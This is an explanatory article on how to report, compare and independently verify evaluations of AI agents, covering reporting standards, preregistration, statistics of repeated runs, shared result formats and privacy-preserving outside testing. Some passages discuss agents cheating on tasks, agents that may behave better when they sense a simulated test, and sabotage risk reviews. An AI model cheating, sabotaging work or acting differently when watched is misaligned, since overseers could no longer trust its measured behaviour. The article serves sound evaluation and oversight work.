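The answer key can be wrong too. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. When the key was wrong, an agent that solved the task and was confident in its answer looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent appeared better at predicting its own failures. A protocol should therefore state who checked the key. This matters most for private tasks, where outsiders can't find the errors themselves.

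### Exclusions and comparison with people

Almost every test produces some runs that staff want to throw out, because a server crashed or a task turned out to be impossible. If they decide after seeing the scores, they can easily justify excluding failures. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 runs, a score of 80%. If staff attribute 40 of the 100 failures to technical faults and drop them, the score rises to 87%. The faults may be real, but they could also have affected some of the passes. The protocol should list the permitted reasons for exclusion before the test begins. Afterwards the firm can publish the number of excluded runs, the reasons, and the score with those runs counted as failures, without releasing their transcripts.

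A model's score is also easier to interpret beside a human score. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how capable it was. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They point out a flaw in this comparison, which is that the virology experts had to find every correct answer while Gemini only had to pick one.

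The protocol should therefore state how many people took the test, what their qualifications were and how the firm recruited them. It should also state any difference between their test and the agent's, such as more time or fewer tasks. None of this requires naming the participants. If a human comparison isn't feasible, STREAM asks developers to explain why and offer another reference point. For the firm, this could be the previous version of its agent.

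### What STREAM grades

McCaslin and colleagues began with an earlier checklist by one of their co-authors. They revised their draft with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The resulting 28 criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What readers should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, what a score would prove, and what a typical question looks like |
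| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many items there are, and who or what grades them |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the developer tested, with which safeguards and how much effort |
| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, and what would have changed its mind |

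The standard is also a scoring rubric. A report earns 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 otherwise. Information counts only if it is in the report itself, even if the test's designers have published it elsewhere. A developer that omits a sensitive detail can still get credit if an outside party has seen it and provides an attestation. Five people used a late draft to grade two real reports, and the team then clarified the wording to reduce disagreement between graders.

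STREAM grades only the reporting of a test, so a developer could run a badly designed test, describe it completely and earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. A high mark means an expert has enough information to find the test's flaws. STREAM also weights every criterion equally, so a report can score well and still omit the one detail a particular reader needs.

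Reed and colleagues, all of whom had worked on STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, and the comparison uses 23. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of these, but no single test came close to 16. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least in part, and the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. Two tests in the o3 report met 11 of 20 and 8 of 22.

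No report met the other seven criteria, which included providing sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have led to a different conclusion. A developer might have good reasons to withhold the first two. Gaps that only some developers left are harder to excuse, because secrecy is an unlikely reason to omit the kind of detail that a competitor has already published about the same test. For example, all three developers used a version of the virology test, but Google was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals for it and the only one to leave out the human scores.

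These results are a starting point, not a current ranking. All three reports came out before STREAM, so none could have followed it. Grading involves judgement, and the team settled a few disagreements by majority vote, then invited the companies to object. Version 1 of STREAM was still the latest in October 2025, and it covers only question sets and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology. A version for agents would also need to cover permissions and side effects.

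### Registering the plan before the results

A complete protocol can still mislead if the firm writes it after seeing the results. The firm could run several tests and describe only the one that went well, and readers would have no way to know about the others. Suppose a new version of an agent is no better than the old one, and the firm compares them on ten benchmarks. If each benchmark has an independent 5% chance of showing a false improvement, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

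Preregistration addresses this problem. Researchers file their plan in a time-stamped repository before they collect data, so readers can later compare it with the report. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version for AI with six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. The evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase. At the end of the sixth, they add the final report and explain every departure from the plan. They may depart from it, since a pilot run may reveal a broken task, but anyone could see if the firm's plan required five attempts per task and its report gave only the best one.

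Preregistration can't fix a poor test or prove that the firm registered its plan before running the test. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages firms from running the test first, because reviewers may ask for changes that can't be made once the data are collected. That protection depends on someone reviewing the plan. PREP-Eval also allows private registration, which suits a firm with secret tasks but lets it withhold the plan along with a bad result.

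A firm can make a private plan partly checkable by publishing its hash, a short code computed from the file. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the code and detect even a one-character change. But the firm could publish hashes for five plans and reveal only the one that gave good results. It should therefore announce each test when it publishes the hash, naming the agent version and the date results are due, so that outsiders can see if any results are missing.

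Most of the evidence that preregistration helps comes from medicine and psychology, where it tends to reduce false positives, according to Carro and colleagues. They demonstrate PREP-Eval on five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so nobody yet knows how much it would change the results AI companies publish. Few evaluators seem to use preregistration. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a project page on the funding site Manifund, cites a finding that none of 635 benchmarks had an entry in the preregistration field of a documentation scheme called Evaluation Cards. The page promotes a tool for checking such commitments, so its author has an interest in showing that few evaluators preregister.

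### A one-page protocol for the invented firm

The firm could register and publish the following page before it tests version 4 of its coding agent.

| Part | What the firm publishes | Withheld | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The firm's own staff, who have an interest in the result | Nothing | |
| Claim | Version 4 fixes a reported bug and makes no unrequested change in at least 80% of runs. A lower score counts against the claim. A higher score supports it only for projects of similar size. | Nothing | |
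| Tasks | 400 bug reports that staff wrote in 2026, divided at random: 5 for exploration, 295 for tuning and 100 for the final score | **WITHHELD:** the tasks | The schema, five invented tasks with their difficulty, and the range of project sizes |
| Environment and permissions | An isolated machine without internet access. The agent can write to the whole machine, as it can for most customers. The task prompt forbids changes outside the project folder. | Nothing | |
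| Model version | The exact version and host, both the same as customers get, with all safeguards on | Nothing | |
| Scaffold | Version number, list of tools, and the point at which it shortens the history. No person approves actions. | **WITHHELD:** the system prompt | A plain summary of its instructions and limits, including any warning about deletions |
| Elicitation | Two engineers worked for ten days and tried 23 configurations, using only the exploration and tuning tasks | **WITHHELD:** the wording of the prompts | One line on each change and its effect on the score |
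| Limits | 60 minutes and 2 million tokens per run; 8 GB of memory guaranteed, with the run killed at 12 GB. A run that hits a limit fails. | Nothing | |
| Runs | Five per task, 500 in all: three with the original instruction and two with it reworded | **WITHHELD:** the instructions | One invented instruction with its two rewordings |
| Scoring | A run passes if the bug is gone and the agent has made no unrequested change. The firm reports the share of runs that pass and the number of tasks that pass all five. | **WITHHELD:** the automatic checks | A description of what they check |
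| Graders | A named model decides whether the instruction covered each change. Two engineers grade 100 random runs without seeing its decisions, and the firm reports how often they agree with it. | **WITHHELD:** task text in the grader's prompt | The prompt with that text blacked out |
| Exclusions | Only runs that the firm's own servers interrupt, each of which staff repeat once. The firm also reports the score with the interrupted runs counted as failures. | **WITHHELD:** server logs | The number of exclusions by cause |
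| Comparison with people | Six contract engineers, each with at least three years' experience, attempt 30 of the final tasks, drawn at random. They get the same tools but four hours per task. | **WITHHELD:** their names | Their qualifications and how the firm recruited them |
| Registration | The date of the plan, the date when results are due, and a hash of the full plan with its private fields | **WITHHELD:** the full plan | This page |

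## Reporting results so that they can be compared

After running its protocol, the invented firm has 500 results, each a pass or a fail. It can publish figures based on these results without revealing any of its tasks. To compare the firm's agent with another, an outsider needs to know how the firm calculated the score, how much chance could have affected it, and which settings the firm used.

### What to report from repeated runs

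An agent that succeeds in 60% of independent runs scores 99% (1 − 0.4⁵) if one success in five attempts is enough, and 8% (0.6⁵) if all five must succeed. Evaluators usually write the first measure as pass@5 and the second as pass^5. Pass@5 makes sense when somebody can check the attempts and keep a good one, as with code that has reliable tests. An agent that changes customers' bookings needs pass^5, because one bad run can do damage.

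In practice, runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, because an agent finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible. The correlation between runs of a task, ρ (rho), is 0 if every task is equally hard for the agent and 1 if all runs of a task end the same way. With ρ = 0.5, and success rates that follow a beta distribution across tasks, the same agent would score about 83% on pass@5 and 34% on pass^5. Readers can't calculate either figure from the 60% average alone.

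Correlation also makes the average less certain. The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For n tasks with k runs each and a success rate of p, it is:

SE = √[p(1 − p) ÷ (nk) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)]

If 60 tasks are each run five times, an average of 60% has a standard error of 2.8 points when the analyst treats all 300 runs as independent. If the correlation ρ between runs of the same task is 0.5, the variance triples and the standard error rises to 4.9 points. The 95% interval widens from about ±5.5 points to about ±9.6.

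Repeating the same tasks does little to reduce the standard error. Even with unlimited runs of those 60 tasks, it would stay at about 4.5 points, whereas running 300 different tasks once each would bring it down to 2.8. But a single run of each task can't show how reliably the agent completes it, so an evaluator with a fixed budget has to trade the number of tasks against the number of runs per task.

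An evaluator doesn't have to choose a single score for readers. It can publish the number of tasks that the agent passed each possible number of times:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 11 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 21 |

These six counts don't reveal any task, but a reader can use them to compute the average success rate (180 of 300 runs, or 60%), the share of tasks with at least one success (82%), the share with five successes (35%) and the standard error (5.0 points).

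### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

The standard error of 4.9 points applies when the 60 tasks are treated as a sample from a larger pool, since another sample could have been easier or harder. Someone who cares only about those 60 tasks can ignore that source of uncertainty, which would reduce the standard error in the same example, with ρ at 0.5, to 2.0 points.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the items that could have been in it. They compared ways of estimating both, using 22 models and three sets of questions. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but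 not in generalized accuracy.

For example, suppose two agents score 60% and 67% on the same 60 tasks. For those tasks alone, the gap has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the result is meant to apply to similar tasks, the standard error could be nearly 7 points when the agents tend to fail different tasks, and a 7-point lead is then weak evidence that one agent is better. The standard error is smaller when both agents tend to fail the same tasks, because comparing them task by task cancels much of the variation in difficulty.

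Evaluators often publish an interval without saying which kind of accuracy it describes. NIST points out that the usual formula, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals too wide for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions.

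The mixed models can also show differences in behaviour that equal averages hide. A group of AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, their results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. A user could therefore learn which table problems to keep away from those models, but doing the same with the logic questions would help less.

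The invented firm claims that its agent succeeds in at least 80% of runs on projects of similar size, which is a claim about generalized accuracy. With 100 tasks, five runs each and ρ = 0.5, the agent would have to score about 86% for the whole 95% interval to lie above 80%. Even then, the interval would apply only to tasks like those the firm's staff write.

### A shared format for results

Two published scores for the same model on the same test can differ widely. LLaMA 65B has scores of 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from evaluators who used different software to put the questions to the model and grade its answers. Many authors call this software a harness, a word also used for an agent's scaffold. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports differences of up to 20 percentage points between nominally identical evaluations.

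Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a standard file format for results and a public database to hold them. By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results, which contributors had translated from 31 formats. Each record describes one evaluation run of one model:

| Part of the record | What it holds | What the invented firm could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, their relationship to the model's developer, and whether the result comes from a run or a publication | The firm's name, and a note that it sells the agent |
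| Model | The model's exact name and the service or software that ran it | The version and host that customers get |
| Configuration | Settings such as temperature (how random the output is), token limits, tools and time limits | All of them, with the agent's permissions under additional details |
| Results | Each measure, its scale, whether higher is better, the score and its uncertainty | The share of runs that pass, its standard error and the six counts of successes |
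| Individual items (optional) | Prompts, outputs and scores for each task | Nothing |

The note about selling the agent matters because the format labels the evaluator as the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor of the record. None of these labels shows that a firm that builds an agent on another company's model has an interest in the score.

Few people would fill in such records by hand, so Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for the logs of three widely used evaluation programs. The converter for Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's program, copies the start time, software version, scores, standard errors, tools, limits and sandbox settings. Other contributors wrote converters for public leaderboards, but these can copy only what the leaderboard displays. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that is little more than the accuracy and standard error for each pairing of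 scaffold and model. The format accepts incomplete records because requiring complete ones would exclude most existing results. On average across the 31 formats, only 23% of records include the temperature.

A firm can submit a result without its test items by labelling the dataset "other", the category for private data, and leaving out the optional file of individual items. It can't keep the file and remove only the prompts, because the format requires them. Without the file, readers can't see the result for each task, so the six counts are worth adding to the main record.

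For agents, the optional file can hold whole sessions. An entry of the "agentic" type stores the messages in order, with the tool calls and their results, and can add token use, timing and errors. Such an entry is a transcript, so publishing it raises the same problems as publishing any other transcript. The invented firm could publish sessions for its five invented tasks in a separate record, which would show how the agent works without exposing the real test. The format only partly supports systems in which several agents work together. Batzner and colleagues cite other projects that standardise how evaluators set up and run agents, rather than how they store the results.

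Shared records make it easier to see differences that an average hides. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2% with the CORE-Agent scaffold. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% with Claude Code and 51.1% with CORE-Agent. A leaderboard that listed one score per model could put either model ahead, depending on the scaffold.

Item-level records also expose errors that a careful protocol can miss. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 tests from HELM, a suite developed at Stanford, and compared the answers with the official ones. In one test, the rerun and the official results each had 1,000 examples with the same identification numbers, but no examples in common. A newer version of a data-handling library had changed the order of the rows, so the same random seed picked different examples. The converted records contain a hash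 of each item's text, which revealed the mismatch. Anyone who had matched the items by number would have compared answers to different questions.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used this database to check how well evaluators document their results. They combined it with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and used software to match the different names that sources use for the same thing. The audit, from June 2026, covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organisations. It groups the results into 50,461 entries, each for one combination of model, benchmark and measure.

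Of those entries, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For most benchmarks, the audit looked only for the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. For agent benchmarks, it also looked for the evaluation software, the plan and the limits. No agent entry gave the plan or the limits. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders' entries gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers' entries gave none.

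For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. The audit found 181 groups in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the measure's scale. The 51.9% is the audit's most striking figure but also its weakest, because the 181 groups correspond to less than 0.4% of the entries. When Ghosh and colleagues counted model-benchmark pairs instead, they found a difference this large in 7.2% of the pairs that several parties had reported on.

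The audit can't show why settings are missing or why scores differ. A blank field may mean that the evaluator kept the setting secret, never recorded it, or published it somewhere the converter didn't search. Some hosted models don't let users set a temperature. The same caution applies to the earlier finding that none of the 635 benchmarks has an entry for preregistration. Evaluation Cards reserves that field and doesn't fill it from its sources, so the zero may mean only that nobody has filled it in yet.

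Chance could explain some of the differences in scores, since the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error. Suppose two organisations each run the example agent once on the same 60 tasks, with identical settings and ρ = 0.5. Their scores will differ by more than 5 points about 36% of the time.

Other differences between reported scores could arise because the scores belong to different benchmarks or models. In a check of 200 benchmark names, the matching software was right 77.4% of the time, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that it can merge distinct benchmarks. The audit lists Llama 3.2 with scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on the same knowledge test. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same one. Complete records from both would show whether they did.

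### What happened when governments shared a protocol

The most direct way to find out whether a common protocol gives consistent results is to have several teams run it separately on the same agent. The International Network's third joint testing exercise came close to doing this. It was under way by July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025), so the models tested are now old. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the nine participants, which were eight countries and the European Commission.

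One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran all the main tests, once for each model and language, and the other participants graded the transcripts in their own languages. This half tried out shared grading but did not test whether separate teams would get the same score. The other half covered cybersecurity. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office agreed on a baseline set-up, and then each varied different settings. The analysis shows what a shared protocol has to specify, but because it compares settings rather than institutes, it doesn't show how closely the three would have agreed.

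Grading was harder to standardise than the participants expected. Even with common instructions, people disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some annotators forced a verdict on unclear cases, while others marked them as not applicable. The participants also had to rewrite the instructions for the two models used as automated graders. Depending on the language, one model's verdicts differed from the human ones on 15–36% of tasks and the other's on 23–41%.

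The human annotators passed only about 35% of the runs, so a grader that failed every run without reading it would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. At the top of their ranges, the automated graders' disagreement rates were no better than that. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* explains that the institute has since taken part in a follow-up exercise with more realistic tasks, partly to explore such inconsistencies.

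The cybersecurity tests used two sets of hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle. On the easier set of 79, one model solved 45 puzzles in some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 39. For about half the puzzles, then, a second run of the same model could reverse the result of the first. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which supports the invented firm's choice of five runs, at least for tests like these.

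The same increase in temperature worsened one model's results and barely affected the other's. Seah and colleagues suggest that this was because the models had different values for two other settings that limit the choice of the next word. Recording only the temperature and the token limit, the two settings that Ghosh and colleagues require for most tests, would not have been enough to explain the difference.

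Errors in the test setup caused some of the failures. The instructions for one puzzle named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the test machine could not download a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. Any institute that used the same machine would also have recorded a score of zero and reached the same wrong conclusion about the models.

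### When comparable scores are wrong

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) argues that this problem is widespread in tests of agents. Errors can enter when the tasks don't represent the ability being tested, when simulated users don't behave like real people, and when the grading is wrong. Caban gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1, and proposes that the validity of the whole test can be no higher than the product of the three. If the stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the final score preserves at most 42%.

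Caban draws on other researchers' audits of well-known benchmarks. In τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Success rates on the retail tasks moved by up to 9 points when researchers changed the model that played the customer. In *UTBoost* (2025), stricter checks of the agents' code affected 24% of the leaderboard entries on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on the smaller SWE-bench Lite. (Caban reverses the two figures.) The agents on each leaderboard had faced the same tasks and rules, so their scores were comparable, but the rules had let faulty work pass.

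A fixed rule can be consistent and still be wrong. Caban gives the example of a grader that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. It would always accept an answer saying that Paris is not the capital. Repeated runs can't reveal the error, and neither can testing at a second laboratory with the same grader. The invented firm could make the same kind of mistake if its automatic checks looked for deletions only inside the project folder, because an agent that deleted a backup elsewhere would pass on every run.

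The formula is less convincing than the examples. Caban presents it as a heuristic and doesn't prove it. The product is not a true upper limit, because errors can offset each other, as when overly easy tasks raise a score and an overly strict grader lowers it. Caban's figures are also rough, since the table of benchmarks applies the 38% from τ-bench's airline tasks to its retail tasks. The table gives no validity for grading, because Caban found no suitable measurement for any of the benchmarks, so the formula yields no total for any real test.

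A flawed test can give misleading scores and still show which of two agents is better. If an agent that does nothing scores 38%, a score of 60% does not mean that an agent can handle 60% of customers' requests. An agent that scores 70% on the same tasks may still be better than one that scores 60%, but that inference holds only if the flaw affects both agents alike, which evaluators should not assume. In the joint exercise, a keyword search of failed attempts flagged possible faults in the test machines at a rate of 40% for one model and 13% for the other.

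Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. The joint exercise's disagreement rates were not corrected for chance either. Caban and three AI models coded the papers independently and agreed well on whether each paper reported such a measure. They agreed much less on whether a paper used such measures wrongly or not at all. The survey puts that share at about 80%, but the coders' individual estimates ran from 61% to 84%, and their agreement fell below the minimum that Caban recommends for exploratory work. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different failures, so these figures do not describe the field as a whole.

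The remedy is to test the automated grader itself. The invented firm already plans to have two engineers check it on 100 runs. The firm could also grade two agents that should fail every bug-fixing task, one that does nothing and one that fixes the bug but deletes a file. Publishing both agents' scores would give outsiders some evidence that the checks work, without revealing the checks.

### Comparing cheating rates

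Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. Among other things, it compares AI agents by how often they cheat. Readers need to know more before ranking agents by cheating rate, even though it looks simpler than a benchmark score.

The definition of cheating matters most, because evaluators can disagree about cases such as the downloaded fixes in Liu and Han's early runs. Readers therefore need the rules given to the agent, the instructions given to the graders, and a statement of whether failed attempts count as cheating.

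The cheating rate also depends on how often an agent has the opportunity to cheat. Suppose an agent cheats in 40 of 1,000 runs but gives up in 600 of them before it could cheat. Its rate is 4% of all runs and 10% of the runs in which it could have cheated. A more capable agent might cheat less because it can finish the task honestly, but might cheat more on harder tasks. Publishing the success rate next to the cheating rate for each scenario would help readers distinguish these cases.

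The number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 50 in each of 20 scenarios, and the agent cheats in 40 runs, a rate of 4%. If it is equally likely to cheat in every run, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points. If all 40 cases come from one scenario, the standard error is about 4 points when the rate is used as an estimate for similar scenarios, because another choice of scenarios might have left that one out.

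Grading errors distort low rates the most. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, an agent that never cheats will appear to cheat 1% of the time. An agent that cheats in half its runs will still show a rate near 50%, even if the grader misses a few cases. If one agent's reported rate is 1% and another's is 4%, the difference could therefore come from the grader or the choice of scenarios. A difference between 4% and 50% across many scenarios would be hard to explain that way.

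Large gaps can still come from the set-up. The reader needs to know whether each agent ran in its own developer's scaffold or a common one, and with which reasoning setting and safeguards. It also matters whether the agents could tell they were being tested. In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least seven English-language runs in which an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated, and some agents carried out harmful tasks while warning against doing the same in the real world. An agent could also behave better in a simulation than with a customer's files, and its measured cheating rate would then be too low.

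## Letting outsiders test on data they cannot see

Readers still have to take the invented firm's word that the 100 private tasks were sound and that the agent passed the runs the firm says it passed. The firm could send the tasks to an outside evaluator, but every extra copy makes a leak more likely, and its contracts forbid it to release customers' transcripts. Evaluators also need to protect their own test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing of private AI systems has to protect both sides, and that existing methods protect the evaluator least.

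### A neutral host holds the data

Sequestered data is test data that a trusted host holds and never shows to the developers whose models are tested on it. The data's owner gives the host a dataset and a task, and a developer gives the host a model, which the owner never receives. The host runs the model on the data, scores the answers and publishes the score.

In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, launched a programme of this kind called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Its road map (NIST, 2026) describes separate tracks for data providers, who learn how leading models perform on their data, and model providers, who learn how their model compares with others. NIST publishes results for each eligible model, listing the dataset, task, model name, measure, score and uncertainty. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, it also names the organisation that submitted the model.

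The first three tests are image analysis, not agent tasks. NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed a single entry in August 2026, called Example Model 1, and NIST does not appear to have announced any others since. Lower scores are better on all three tests:

| Test | Items | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading electrical measurements of quantum dots | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
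| Checking genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Spotting public safety events in video frames | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

Readers can interpret the genome test's score without seeing any genome images. The score combines the rates of two kinds of error, accepting wrong variants and rejecting right ones. If it is a plain average of the two, random guessing would score about 0.5, so the example model did slightly worse than guessing. Given the interval, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

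The host sees everything, so readers have to trust it to keep the data secret, run every model fairly and score the answers correctly. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified. But the road map lists security sufficient for such information as an aim for the finished programme, so a data owner should ask which protections already exist.

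A test can also be poor even if the host runs it correctly. NIST warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. And if the model stays on its developer's servers, the host has to send the questions there, so they are no longer private.

Repeated entries are another weakness. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer that tested 27 private variants on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and then published the best one. If 27 equally good models took a test with a standard error of 2 points, the best score would on average be about 4 points too high. NIST promises in its overview to post results for all submitted systems, which should make this harder to hide.

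### The analysis travels to the data

The data can also stay with its owner while an outsider's program goes to it. OpenMined, a non-profit, develops open-source software for this called PySyft. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of the invented firm's unrequested deletions happened after a user had approved the agent's plan. The request would go like this:

1. The firm loads its session records onto its own server, together with a mock version that has the same fields but invented contents.
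2. The researcher writes a program using the mock records. They submit it with rules stating which data it may use, how it may run and what may leave the server.
3. The firm's staff read the program and the rules, and approve or refuse the request.
4. The server runs the program on the real records and sends back only the answer, such as "6 of 10".

The researcher sees the mock records and the answer, and the firm sees the question. Either can publish the program with the answer so that others can check exactly what it counted.

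Staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried a version of this procedure with OpenMined in 2024. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how Anthropic's model was run on the institute's data without either side handing its material to the other. Both sides' material was supposed to be secret, so the program ran on sealed hardware of the kind described below. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

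The team concluded that getting people to agree was the slow part. But the pilot used only public material: GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of biology questions. It is good evidence that the procedure works, but it doesn't show much about how long a company's lawyers would take if the data were real customers' records.

In March 2026 the NIST centre now called CAISSI signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will use PySyft for evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. One planned use is measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity, and the findings are meant to inform voluntary standards. NIST does not appear to have reported any findings yet.

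This arrangement requires the reader to trust the firm that owns the data. If the firm leaves three deletions out of the records it loads, no outside program can count them. The firm could also refuse any request likely to embarrass it, so it should publish how many requests it refuses and why.

Answers can expose a customer in the same ways as published counts, so staff also have to check each request against earlier ones.

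### An outside party inspects the material and signs

A person has to read the withheld material to answer some questions. In an attestation, an outside party signs a statement that it has seen the material and that specific claims about it are true. The reader sees only the statement and has to trust the signer's judgement and honesty.

METR has done this for Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the danger that a Claude model might deliberately undermine its users' work. For the first report, METR (2025) received the unredacted version and a draft review by one of Anthropic's teams. Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's published reasons for them. It also tried to mark every conclusion that drew on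 nonpublic evidence, so readers can tell which ones they can't check.

A useful attestation is specific enough to be wrong. "We reviewed the firm's evaluation and found it robust" tells a customer almost nothing. A reviewer of the invented firm's test might instead write:

> On 3 November we read all 100 final tasks. In four of them, the instructions contradict the answer key. We drew 100 of the 500 runs at random, graded them ourselves and disagreed with the firm on two. The firm did not show us its system prompt.

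The statement should also identify the version the reviewer saw. METR published two dated versions of its Opus 4.6 review, with an appendix explaining how they differ. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the withheld evidence behind a later review, including five redacted passages and the answers to more than two dozen questions.

The sample size limits what a reviewer can attest to. If the reviewer regrades 30 of the 500 runs and finds no mistakes, the firm could still have misgraded up to about 9% of all runs (at 95% confidence). Regrading 100 runs with no mistakes lowers that to about 3%. The reviewer has to draw the sample, because the firm could choose runs it knows it graded correctly.

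The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on information policy, observes that organisations may judge themselves more forgivingly than outsiders would. An outside reviewer also has a reason to be lenient if the firm chooses, pays and can replace them, because they may hope for more work. The firm can reduce this pressure by paying the whole fee before the review starts and letting somebody else choose the reviewer. Legal liability for false assurance, which the NTIA also discusses, would give reviewers a reason to be strict but might deter some from taking the work.

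The reviewer's right to publish probably matters most. If the firm can suppress a bad review, the public will see only good ones, however honest each reviewer is. The contract should let the reviewer publish whatever it finds, and list in advance the few things the firm may cut. Fortune (2026) reported in January that nobody was forcing AI developers to commission outside evaluations or report them to a set standard, so the contract has to set terms that regulation would set in other industries.

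### Fixing a test set with a hash

A reviewer who reads the tasks in November can't tell whether the firm rewrote them in October, after seeing the results. A hash commitment lets the reviewer check this, as it does for the firm's registered plan. Before testing, the firm publishes a short code computed from the task file, and the reviewer later recomputes the code to confirm that it matches. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a code of 64 characters, and even a small change to the input changes the code. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, or to recover a long, unpredictable file from its code.

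The firm publishes the code for its test file before the test, and the reviewer checks the file against the code afterwards. An outside party, such as a public registry, has to record the publication date.

If a file is short or predictable, outsiders can guess its contents and check the guess against the published code. For example, if the firm commits to a secret pass mark of 80%, anyone could compute the codes for every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. To prevent this, the firm adds a long random string to the file before hashing it, and reveals the string only when it reveals the file.

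Hashing each task separately also helps. If the firm publishes 100 codes, one per task and each made with its own random string, the reviewer can ask to see ten tasks chosen at random and check each against its code. The firm can later release five tasks and prove they came from the original set without showing the other 95.

A matching code shows only that the file has not changed since the recorded date. The tasks in it could still be trivially easy, and the firm may never have run its agent on them.

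### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so not even the owner of the machine can read it. Each chip contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a list of hashes of the software running in the enclave. Before sending anything in, both parties check that those hashes match software they have inspected. Engineers call the signed list an attestation too, but it only identifies the software and doesn't show that a test is any good.

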